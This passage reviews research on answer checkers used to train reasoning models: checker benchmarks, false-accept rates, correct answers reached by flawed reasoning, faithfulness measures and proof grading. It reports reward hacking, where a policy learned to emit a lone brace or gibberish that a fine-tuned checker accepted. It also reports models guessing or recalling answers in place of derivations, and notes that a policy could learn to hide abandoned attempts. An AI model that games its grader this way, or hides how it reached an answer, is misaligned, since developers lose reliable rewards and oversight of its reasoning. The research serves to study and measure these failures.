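The fine-tuned version of R1-Distill looked like an easy improvement. Huang and colleagues had trained it on about 20,000 of the model's own assessments, keeping only those that agreed with GPT-4o, and both its precision and its recall went up. But policies trained with it did worse than policies trained with general-verifier, and in two of three cases they did worse than with no model at all. Each figure below is for the best checkpoint of the run:

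| Training problems and test | Before training | Rules alone | Rules, then general-verifier | Rules, then fine-tuned R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, six mathematics tests | 41.0% | 55.0% | 57.0% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-OR1, six mathematics tests | 41.0% | 58.7% | 60.6% | 55.5% |
| General science, GPQA-Diamond | 36.4% | 41.4% | 45.0% | 35.9% |

In the DeepScaleR run, the training reward jumped after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with a long stretch of meaningless text, which the checker accepted. The two rewards also diverged after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on the science problems. The rules did not prevent this, because responses that failed them went on to the model.

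The labelled test answers came from a model solving the problems in the ordinary way, so they were a poor test of how the checker would treat an opening brace. Huang and colleagues built 13 kinds of junk answer for 471 problems to measure that. Fine-tuning had made R1-Distill easier to fool with misleading opening phrases (from 21.7% to 35.0% of attempts) and empty symbols (from 23.6% to 29.5%). It had made the model harder to fool with gibberish (from 20.8% to 10.6%), although gibberish was one of the two tricks the policy used.

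The original R1-Distill was nearly as easy to fool, yet no policy exploited it during training. The researchers suspect that their policies weren't strong enough to find its weaknesses. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same starting model did find the weaknesses of the fine-tuned version. Runs with general-verifier also showed no sign of hacking, even though it accepted 22% to 28% of some kinds of junk. An attack test can reveal a weakness without showing whether a given policy will find it.

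xVerify held up much better. It gives a verdict without writing any reasoning first, and the 3-billion-parameter version accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds of junk. When it reviewed the rejected answers in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Since xVerify is fine-tuned too, fine-tuning in itself isn't what makes a checker exploitable. Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning gives an attacker more to steer, and that training on plain right-or-wrong verdicts teaches a checker to ignore irrelevant text.

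### Two benchmarks called VerifyBench

Two unrelated benchmarks of answer checkers are called *VerifyBench*. The one by Li, Li and colleagues (2025) contains 3,989 university-level and competition questions in four sciences, each with one response from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Experts labelled 45% of the responses as right. The table compares the most accurate checker, a 9-billion-parameter xVerify model, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model not specially trained to check answers.

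| Subject | xVerify, accuracy | xVerify, recall | Qwen, accuracy | Qwen, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83.0% | 54.1% | 78.2% | 92.0% |
| Physics | 93.8% | 92.8% | 86.7% | 98.2% |
| Chemistry | 96.3% | 94.5% | 89.5% | 82.2% |
| Biology | 90.0% | 91.1% | 68.7% | 83.0% |
| All | 91.0% | 84.8% | 83.5% | 93.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that specialized checkers are more accurate but miss right answers, while general models accept answers more freely. If 45% of the answers are right, the overall figures imply that xVerify accepts about 4% of wrong answers and Qwen about 25%. The missed answers are mainly a problem in mathematics, and in chemistry and biology the specialized checker was better on both measures. The checkers had to read a full response, about 4,500 tokens on average, and give a verdict within eight tokens. Reasoning models such as R1-Distill produced no valid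 verdicts under that limit, so the table compares only immediate verdicts.

The other *VerifyBench* (2025) has a separate hard set, VerifyBench-Hard, made up of answers on which strong models gave conflicting verdicts. People then labeled these answers, and the best checkers judge about 88% of them correctly. Gupta and Joshi report that general models lose about 20 points of accuracy on the hard items, while the best systems lose 8.

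The same work also tested how accurate a judge must be for training on it to help. Training on judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the policy worse than it started, while training on judges at 92% or more improved it. These figures are only a rough guide, because accuracy doesn't distinguish between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. On general science, Math-Verify accepted only 47% of right answers. If half the answers were right, its accuracy would be about 73%, well within the range where judges did harm. Yet the policy trained with it improved from 36.4% to 41.4% on GPQA-Diamond, probably because almost every answer it rewarded was right.

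### Answers that are mathematical objects

Rule-based checkers work best when the answer is a number. In graduate-level mathematics and physics, the answer may be a matrix, a set, an inequality or a piecewise function, each of which can be written in many valid ways. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Meta, gives an example in which a SymPy comparison failed to match two equal formulas containing the same infinite product. The formulas use different names for the index, $n$ and $m$, and different notation for its range, and the reference answer begins with the words "The generating function is".

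The researchers collected 200 answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed, 100 in each direction. Two people judged each one, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both gave the same verdict. The published precision and recall figures imply this breakdown:

| Dispute | Cases | o3 right | Math-Verify right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify rejects, o3 accepts | 75 | 70 | 5 |
| Math-Verify accepts, o3 rejects | 93 | 88 | 5 |

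The first row fits the evidence above that rules reject right answers. The second is surprising because Math-Verify's acceptances were nearly always correct on ordinary mathematics. The researchers deliberately took equal numbers of each kind of dispute, so the study doesn't show how common these false accepts are. The sample also leaves out every answer on which the two graders agreed, so the result doesn't mean that Math-Verify is right only 6% of the time in general. But it does show that a developer can't assume the near-perfect precision of rules on short answers will hold for answers like these.

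Training results point the same way. Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on two sets of problems with three checkers. The scores average their own benchmark, two multiple-choice tests and two years of the AIME:

| Checker | DeepScaleR, mostly short answers | Principia, mathematical objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Math-Verify | 28.7% | 16.3% |
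| general-verifier | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model | 30.5% | 31.8% |

The choice of checker made little difference when answers were short, but it determined whether training worked at all when they were mathematical objects. general-verifier judged 82.7% of the 168 disputed answers correctly, but the policy trained with it ended up worse than the untrained model. The same checker had helped in experiments by Huang and colleagues, where the answers were simpler and rule-based checks ran first.

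GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage because it also wrote the Principia problems and supplied their reference answers by majority vote. But the gain carried over to tests whose answers are easy to judge. On the 2024 AIME, the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B on Principia scored 22.7%, compared with 5.5% for the one trained with Math-Verify. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues) also found that strong language models agree closely with people when given a reference answer, and that rule-based rewards could get worse as the training data grew to include more free-form answers from more subjects.

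### How often an accepted answer is right

A checker's error rates don't settle how far to trust its verdicts, because that also depends on how often the policy is right. If a share $p$ of the policy's answers are right, and the checker has false-accept rate $\rho^+$ and false-reject rate $\rho^-$, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p(1-\rho^-)}{p(1-\rho^-) + (1-p)\rho^+}$$

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, measured both rates for two checkers on MATH-500, and Gupta and Joshi report the results. A language model falsely accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and falsely rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker had no false accepts and rejected 10.4% of right answers. Here is what those rates would mean for 1,000 answers from a weak policy and 1,000 from a strong one:

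| | Policy solves 20% | Policy solves 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers the model accepts | 168 | 670 |
| Wrong answers the model accepts | 269 | 67 |
| **Share of the model's acceptances that are right** | **38%** | **91%** |
| Right answers the rules accept | 179 | 717 |
| Wrong answers the rules accept | 0 | 0 |

With the weak policy, most of the model's rewards go to wrong answers, although the model is no worse than before. A developer who tested it on a strong policy's answers would see 91% precision and might expect the same on harder problems.

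A learned grader can also lean towards rejecting answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. If 20% of the answers it graded were right, 88% of those it accepted would be right. But researchers made the wrong answers in that test by corrupting right ones, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

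### Which side to believe

The same rates show which of Cai's two checkers would be right when they disagree. If the rules accept an answer and the model rejects it, the answer is right, because the rules made no false accepts. If the rules reject an answer and the model accepts it, how often the model is right depends on the policy. Assuming the two checkers err independently on right answers, the weak policy would produce about 17 right answers and 269 wrong ones in this second group, so the model would be right in only 6% of these cases. With the strong policy the numbers would be 70 and 67, so the model would be right about half the time.

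A better model is more likely to be right when it accepts an answer that the rules rejected. In such cases, general-verifier was right 90% of the time on competition mathematics, and o3 was right 93% of the time on mathematical objects. So for a short numerical answer, an acceptance by well-tested rules deserves more trust than a model's rejection. A rejection by the rules deserves much less trust, especially if the policy usually solves such problems and the model rarely accepts that policy's wrong answers. For mathematical objects, a strong model is more reliable than the rules, whether it accepts or rejects the answer. The exception is a response that isn't an attempt at an answer, such as a lone brace, which the rules correctly reject but a model may accept. Developers can use this pattern by sending only some answers to a model, or by correcting the reward for known error rates.

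Graders of programs tend to make the opposite of the usual error, accepting wrong answers because they run too few tests. Gupta and Joshi report that using 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, cut models' measured success rates by up to 28.9%. But added tests can be wrong too. When researchers inspected programs that passed the original tests of a similar set, MBPP, but failed a larger collection, only about half of the programs were wrong. Of the tests that language models wrote for software repairs, 61.9% were defective and rejected the known correct repair.

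All of these graders rely on the reference answer, which is sometimes wrong or incomplete. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers collected a model's wrong answers to use as deliberately bad labels. A recheck found that 16.4% of these "wrong" answers were right, because the reference was incomplete or the comparison with it had failed. If the reference is wrong, a rule-based checker and a model that both follow it will agree in rejecting the right answer.

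## Correct answers reached by flawed reasoning

An outcome verifier and a step grader will disagree about a solution that reaches the right answer through an invalid step, even if the answer key is correct and the checker makes no mistakes. How much this matters depends on how common such solutions are. Published rates range from almost none to more than half, and much of that variation comes from how hard the problems were and how strictly reviewers read the solutions.

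### Reading solutions by hand

Wang, Yang and colleagues made one of the early measurements. They had people read right-answer solutions step by step, from general Llama models and Qwen models specialized in mathematics. A reader called a solution flawed if it contained one of four errors:

- **A jump in reasoning.** One Llama solution to an AIME problem gave the answer without any calculation.
- **A logical error**, such as a misused theorem or an unjustified assumption. One solution assumed that $f(0)=1$, $f(1)=1$ and $f(1/2)=-1$, and never explained why.
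- **A calculation error**, which a later error may cancel.
- **A conceptual error**, such as misreading a definition in the problem.

Readers could overlook small slips that did not affect the answer. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning rose with problem difficulty. On the AIME, this share was higher for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model than for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, mainly because the Llama model skipped steps and made logical errors. The study did not include models trained to write long reasoning.

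Mang and colleagues studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained with answer rewards. Four annotators with advanced mathematical training read its solutions to competition problems and sorted the flaws into six types:

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by $x$ without ruling out $x=0$, and the solution happens to be $x=2$ | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Gets a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, when the problem asks for numerator plus denominator (29 either way) | 22 |
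| Inductive overgeneralization | Tests $n=1,2,3$ and declares the rule true for every $n$ | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Derives $x=-827$ from a wrong equation, then writes the correct $x=73$ | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that the triangle with the largest area is equilateral, which turns out to be true | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Gets $x=-5$ instead of 5, when the problem asks for the absolute value | 15 |

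These flaws vary in seriousness. Forgetting to rule out $x=0$ leaves a gap that takes one line to fill, while the method that produced 9/20 is worthless. The most common type is also one of the mildest. Mang and colleagues were stricter than Wang, Yang and colleagues about errors that don't affect the answer. They counted as flawed a solution that derived its answer correctly but made an arithmetic slip in an optional final check.

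They also had people label a larger set of right-answer solutions, from this policy and a second one described below. The labels give these rates:

| Problem set | Right-answer solutions | Flawed |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 316 | 14% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 (the contest that precedes the AIME) | 236 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% |

*ProcessBench* also showed that correct answers more often come from flawed reasoning as problems get harder. Such solutions can therefore be rare on MATH-500 and widespread on olympiad problems.

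### Many attempts and lucky answers

Researchers often report *pass@N*, the chance that at least one of N attempts at a problem has the right answer. It is meant to show the best a policy can do, but it also counts lucky guesses. A program that guessed AIME answers uniformly at random would score 0.1% with one attempt, 6% with 64 attempts and 64% with 1,024.

Wang, Yang and colleagues found this effect in real solutions. The Qwen model solved many more problems when measured by pass@N than by best-of-N selection, but a much larger share of the pass@N successes had flawed reasoning. When people checked the reasoning, the difference between the two measures shrank. Even a perfect grader choosing among the solutions would therefore gain less than pass@N suggests, because many of the correct answers weren't reached by valid reasoning. Sampling more solutions raised accuracy with best-of-N, weighted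 voting and PRM-guided tree search, but the gap between automatic and human grading remained.

The obvious repair is to count an attempt only if its reasoning is valid too. Wen and colleagues call this CoT-Pass@K, where "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning. Mang and colleagues call it verified pass@N. If $D$ of $G$ sampled solutions have both a right answer and valid reasoning, the estimate for $K$ attempts is

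$$1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\bigg/\binom{G}{K}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 solutions have the right answer, but only one of those has valid reasoning. Pass@4 is 73% because it counts all four correct answers ($D=4$), while the checked version is 25% because it counts only the valid solution.

The checked measure depends heavily on the checker, because one wrongly approved solution is enough to count a problem as solved. If a policy produces 50 solutions to a problem with correct answers but flawed reasoning, and a judge has an independent 5% chance of approving each one, the judge will approve at least one 92% of the time.

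### Miracle steps and remembered answers

In a miracle step, the right result appears after reasoning that doesn't lead to it. Mang and colleagues suspected that the policy already had the answer, so they made it answer without reasoning. They used beam search, which keeps the most probable partial outputs during generation, to collect the policy's 64 most probable answers to each problem. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems across the four problem sets. It was among them for 83% of problems where the policy had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with the other types of flaw.

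Sixty-four blind guesses on an AIME problem would include the right answer about 6% of the time, so guessing can't explain these rates. The problems were also hard for the policy, which solved fewer than 20% of competition-level problems in one attempt even with reasoning. Mang and colleagues conclude that the policy had probably memorized some of the answers during pretraining.

The evidence is suggestive but thin. There were only 21 miracle-step solutions, and the policy could often find the answer for the other types too. The candidate lists also look less like memorized answers than one might expect. For a problem whose answer is 809, they included 807, 808 and 810, along with numbers above 999, which can't be AIME answers. Such lists would also fit a network that estimates the answer without writing anything down. Mang and colleagues say the link to memorization is a correlation.

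### Leading models on 32 chosen problems

To see whether stronger models did the same, Mang and colleagues gave 32 problems to four leading models of 2025. Each model wrote one solution per problem, and people read the ones with right answers:

| Model | Right answers | Flawed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42% |
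| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

The researchers picked a problem only if the small Qwen model had reached the right answer at least once in 32 attempts and every such solution was flawed, so these are not general rates. This rule selects problems where an easy but flawed shortcut gives the right answer. In one of them, four points lie on a line, and all four models considered only one possible order of the points.

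Some of the flaws were also small. For example, GPT-5 lost credit on one problem for not ruling out a zero denominator while simplifying. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to write very short solutions, so the annotators couldn't always tell whether a missing step was an error or just not written down. Even so, the test shows that strong models still take such shortcuts, and that GPT-5 took them less often than the others.

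### A rubric reward, and who verified it

Mang and colleagues then tried to remove these flaws through training. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a ten-point rubric for each training problem, designed to catch the six types of flaw without requiring a particular method. They also used it to score sample solutions against the rubrics, and trained a 4-billion-parameter grader to reproduce those scores. They then trained two policies from the same starting model, each for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems. One policy's only reward was the grader's score, and the other's was an answer check.

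On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, verified pass@1024 was 26.7% (8 problems) for the policy trained on answers and 62.6% (about 19) for the one trained on rubrics. The gap between ordinary and verified pass@1024 was 31.2 points for the answer-trained policy and 21.3 for the rubric-trained one. The answer-trained policy's ordinary pass@1024 was therefore about 58%, below the 64% expected from random guessing.

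Gemini verified the solutions, but it had also written the rubrics, scored the grader's training data and helped filter the problems, so the rubric-trained policy might have learned to write solutions that Gemini would pass. Mang and colleagues tested this by comparing Gemini's verdicts with the human labels. Gemini wrongly flagged 93 of 555 sound solutions and passed 9 of 304 flawed ones. Eight of those nine came from the answer-trained baseline, so the errors that inflate verified pass@N seem to have helped the baseline more, and the direction of the result seems to hold.

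The size of the effect is harder to interpret. In the human labels, about 38% of the answer-trained policy's right answers had flawed reasoning, against 33% of the rubric-trained policy's. That gap is much smaller than the headline result suggests, although the rubric-trained policy also got more right answers, probably on harder problems. Most of its gain may come from solving more problems. Some of that could be Gemini's knowledge reaching the policy through the rubrics, and Mang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this from the rest of the gain.

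They also report that miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, while harmless slips rose from 67 to 118 as solutions became longer and more detailed. But they excluded every solution that Gemini had given full marks under the rubric, so the count omits flaws that the rubric could not catch. Such flaws exist, since 17.6% of the solutions that the trained grader scored as perfect were flawed.

### Does rewarding answers breed flawed reasoning?

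Mang and colleagues argue that answer rewards reinforce the shortcut. Wen and colleagues argue that the same rewards make valid reasoning more common because it reaches the right answer more often, the reason given in their theorem. The two studies used related measures but compared different things.

| | Mang and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Answer-trained against rubric-trained policy | One model before and after answer-based training |
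| Size of policy | 4 billion parameters | 32 billion |
| Judge of reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the reference answer and a list of six flaws | An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, three readings, no reference answer |
| Human check of the judge | 859 solutions | Selected difficult cases |

Comparing two trained policies can show that rubrics work better than answer checks, but only the design that Wen and colleagues used can show whether answer checks made the reasoning worse than it was before training.

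Earlier researchers had found that a base model, given enough attempts, matches its trained version on pass@K, and had concluded that training adds no new reasoning. Wen and colleagues saw the same result on the AIME when they counted only answers, but not when they also required valid reasoning. They think the base model caught up by reaching correct answers through luck, which is plausible because random guessing is more likely than not to solve an AIME problem at least once in 1,024 attempts.

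To see when the improvement appears, they repeated the training with the open DAPO recipe. The share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose slowly from the first steps, on both easy and hard training problems. After 180 steps, the policy answered the easy problems correctly on nearly every attempt, but a substantial fraction of those solutions still contained flawed reasoning. On hard problems, answer accuracy improved faster than the share of correct answers with valid reasoning.

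Both sides can therefore be partly right. For example, a policy might get 10% of attempts right before training, with valid reasoning in 40% of those, and 60% right after training, with valid reasoning in 70% of those. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning would halve, from 60% to 30%. But right answers with flawed reasoning would triple as a share of all attempts, from 6% to 18%, and the answer checker would reward all of them.

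The judge is the weak point. The detailed case studies in Wen and colleagues' paper do show real errors, such as a solution that treats a rhombus as a square and still gets the right answer, 480. But these solutions all come from the base model. The claim also requires that the solutions approved from the trained model were sound, and the case studies don't test that. Having the judge read each solution three times helps only if its errors are independent. A judge that passed 20% of flawed solutions on each reading would then pass 0.8% on all three, but the same model is likely to overlook the same error each time.

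Learned judges may also be unreliable at this task. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) tested models on solutions with correct answers but trivial flaws in the reasoning. Some frontier models scored as low as 52% at grading these solutions, although they could solve the problems almost perfectly. People were only 6% worse at grading than at solving. The models often worked out the answer, confirmed that it matched, and dismissed the apparent error in the reasoning.

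A judge that is equally lenient towards both models can still show which one reasons better, but if the trained model's style makes it more lenient, it will exaggerate the gain. However, *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, 2025) also found an improvement, using a measure based on formal logic to look for errors in individual steps, rather than Wen and colleagues' judge. Training on answers reduced these errors, most of all on problems that only the trained model could solve. Samineni cautions that a solution can be free of such errors without being a valid proof.

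On competition mathematics, the evidence suggests that the share of correct answers reached by flawed reasoning falls during training, and no one has shown that it rises. This may not hold for other tasks. Wen and colleagues found no gain on Minerva, which has many physics problems and free-form answers. Learned judges gave worse reasons when developers rewarded only their verdicts, which are much easier to guess than an AIME answer.

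### Newer models and other subjects

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, collected 3,528 solutions by eleven models to contest problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for "solution hacking", meaning that a solution guesses, searches or recalls where the problem calls for a derivation. A panel of three models made the judgement, and no model judged its own work. The table shows some of the results:

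| Model | Answers right | Right answers flagged as hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% |

The panel also flagged more solutions on harder problems. It flagged 2.2% of all solutions, right or wrong, on easy textbook problems, 28.3% on contest problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. The shortcuts varied by subject. In physics, models mostly asserted a formula they should have derived, while in chemistry they tended to recall a likely compound and check that it fitted the data. Wrongly asserted formulas usually give wrong answers, so only 5.2% of right answers in physics were hacks for the three strongest models in a follow-up test.

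A hack can still be valid reasoning, though. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and found six that worked. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because it avoids the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so finding six primes that work proves the answer. A designer who wants valid reasoning therefore has no reason to penalize this solution.

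Ren and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds. On 300 solutions labelled by experts, the panel missed 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. With those error rates, the panel would undercount hacks only if they made up more than about 30% of solutions. If 10% were hacks, it would flag about 21%. The 2.2% rate on easy problems suggests that false alarms are rarer on ordinary solutions than in the expert sample, which deliberately included many suspicious ones. The rates for individual models could therefore be too high or too low.

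An experiment that changed the models' instructions gives better evidence that many of these answers were not derived. Ren and colleagues told the three strongest models not to use shortcuts and let them decline to answer. The models' accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and they declined 22.5% of the time. The share of attempts that reached the right answer without shortcuts fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had come from answers the models couldn't derive when asked to, though the stricter instructions also led to the loss of some properly derived answers.

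Across successive versions of GPT and Gemini, hacking fell as accuracy rose. Claude Opus showed the same pattern until version 4.8, which hacked more than 4.7 and scored lower. The pattern fits the view that training reduces hacking, but companies also change many other things between versions.

On very hard questions, faulty answer keys also cause flawed reasoning to be marked correct. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 with reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. A solution that matches a wrong key must contain a mistake, so when such questions are used in training, an outcome verifier rewards only flawed reasoning on them.

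For questions that depend on knowledge, the available rates of flawed reasoning behind right answers are high but crude. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored the reasoning of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and counted it as flawed if the score fell below 0.8. By that standard, the reasoning was flawed for 68% of right answers on HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several articles. But the rate was also 55% on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, where *ProcessBench* found a wrong step in only 3.5% of solutions with right answers. The two papers tested different models, but a cut-off on a score is probably also a much stricter test than a search for a wrong step.

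The problem can arise in medicine because much of the training material is multiple-choice. In *Gazal-R1*, Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025) describe training a 32-billion-parameter medical model with GRPO on such questions. They chose the format because it makes answers easy to check, but warn that a model can then earn rewards for correct answers reached by incorrect reasoning. This warning does not measure how often that happens.

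### Valid reasoning that did not produce the answer

All of these measurements judge the written solution. A separate question is whether the policy used what it wrote. *Validity* means that the steps are correct and lead to the answer. *Faithfulness* means that the written steps reflect how the policy actually got there. The fraction 16/64 can illustrate all four combinations:

| | Writing produced the answer | Writing did not produce the answer |
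|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | Divides both numbers by 16 and gets 1/4 | Remembers 1/4, then writes out a correct division |
| **Invalid** | Cancels the sixes and gets 1/4 | Remembers 1/4, then writes that the sixes cancel |

A step grader can distinguish the top row from the bottom row but not the left column from the right, because the text in both columns may be identical.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured the difference between the columns. They cut the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability $p_k$ of the answer it had given after the full reasoning. Their *causal importance of reasoning* is

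$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the answer already has a probability of 0.95 at the start and stays there, CIR is 0, and the reasoning made no difference. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.95 for the rest, CIR is about 0.31 in bits.

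Their other measure, *sufficiency of reasoning*, tests whether the text is complete enough to follow. They delete the answer from the reasoning and have a second model try to recover it, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning passes if both attempts give the same answer. Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid, so a policy that really did get 1/4 by cancelling the sixes could score well on both.

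In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with answer rewards on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

The likely reason is that the model could solve many of these tasks without writing out any reasoning. On a matrix puzzle, for example, its reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results. Yu and colleagues also trained a second version to answer directly. It outscored the reasoning version by about 5 points on average on tasks where both measures had ended low, but the reasoning version scored 18 points higher on the other tasks.

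These results don't contradict Wen and colleagues. AIME problems are hard to solve without working through them, so a policy has to use its written reasoning to earn the reward. When a policy can find the answer without writing anything out, rewarding only the answer gives it no incentive to write useful reasoning.

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. The first, tried on eight of the worst tasks, was to train the model to imitate just 64 explanations by o3-mini, with the final answers removed, before answer-based training. Causal importance then ended near 0.4 instead of 0.05, sufficiency rose from below 0.1 to about 0.65, and accuracy was higher too. The second was to add either measure to the answer reward. This usually improved both measures and left accuracy about the same, but it didn't help the model learn tasks it could hardly solve at the start.

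## Grading proofs, where there is no final answer to check

Many mathematics problems ask for a proof of a given statement. Every attempt ends with the same conclusion, so comparing final answers can't separate good attempts from bad ones. The grader has to decide whether the argument is valid. A person or a model can read the proof, or the policy can write it in a formal language that a program can check.

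### How people grade proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. The 13 graders had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of their country's selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and explained why, without knowing which model had written it. They could also abstain or mark a verdict as uncertain. Partway through, the researchers began giving them a list of possible faults written by OpenAI's o4-mini, without its verdict. The graders said the list helped them find errors, and their agreement with o4-mini's own verdicts didn't increase significantly. They judged 43% of the proofs correct.

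Two people graded about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of those. If each grader errs independently at a rate $p$, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2$$

This gives an error rate of about 5% per grader. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error. The true rate could be higher, because two graders who both miss a subtle error will agree.

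The corpus also includes 112 problems with final answers, which allow a direct comparison between proof grading and answer checking. The researchers kept only solutions with the right answer and had people check the reasoning. The two models were about equally good when judged by final answers alone, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect proofs included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109 of those 114.

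### How close model judges come to people

Dekoninck and colleagues tested model judges on 292 of the proofs. Only 36% of these were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would score 64%.

| Judge | One verdict | Majority of five verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the corpus | 83.8% | 88.1% |
| The same model before training | 70.7% | 71.3% |
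| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

GPT-5 agreed with the human labels about as often as two people agreed with each other, although the human figure comes from a different sample of proofs. If 5% of the human labels are wrong and GPT-5's errors are independent of them, its single verdicts were wrong about 6% of the time. GPT-4.1 did worse than a judge that rejects every proof would have.

Three of the four models tested on their own proofs judged them less accurately than they judged other models' proofs. For example, o3 was 77% accurate on its own proofs and 85% to 88% accurate on the others. Developers who use the policy as its own judge may see a similar loss of accuracy.

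Dekoninck and colleagues found that giving the judges a correct solution to compare with did not significantly improve any judge's accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 0.3 points and o3's rose by 2.8. This suggests that a strong model can often distinguish a valid proof from an invalid one without a reference solution, at least when it only has to give a yes-or-no verdict.

### Partial credit and polished mistakes

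A reference solution helps much more when the judge has to award partial credit. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 435 model-written proofs of 145 competition problems on the olympiad scale of 0 to 7. The experts used marking schemes that listed the points for each stage of the argument, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from each problem's reference solution. When two experts graded the same proof, their scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

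The researchers then had o3 grade the same proofs with different aids:

| Aids given to o3 | Average error, in points | Average bias, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution and marking scheme | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| Marking scheme only | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| Reference solution only | 1.33 | +0.48 |
| Neither | 1.68 | +0.92 |

Without either aid, o3 scored weak proofs too high and strong ones too low. It over-scored proofs in the 0–2 range by 1.7 points on average, and it scored proofs in the 5–7 range 0.8 points lower than it did with both aids. It also over-scored proofs by 1.4 points on problems it couldn't solve itself. Ma and colleagues conclude that without a reference, a judge struggles to tell how far a proof has progressed towards a solution. That may be why a reference made so little difference to yes-or-no verdicts, since one serious error is enough to reject a proof.

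They also inspected the 20 proofs where o3's scores with and without the aids differed most, each by at least four points. In 80% of them, a sophisticated presentation hid a fundamental logical error. One proof, of a problem from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, relied on an inequality that fails for some of the values it had to cover. o3 found the error with the aids and gave the proof 1 point, but without them it called the proof essentially correct and gave it 7.

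The best grader in the study took the median of five o3 scores, each made with both aids. When it picked one of 16 proofs for each problem, human graders gave its picks an average of 4.14 points. Always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62, while an o3 judge limited to "correct" or "incorrect" averaged 2.48. Scores on a scale can rank proofs that a yes-or-no judge would label the same.

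This grader still gave more than one point too many to 10.8% of proofs and more than one point too few to 12.2%. Some scores were too low because the model writing the proof had tried a wrong approach before starting again and finding a valid one. People grade the final argument, but the o3 grader also deducted points for the abandoned attempt. A policy trained on such scores could learn to hide its false starts.

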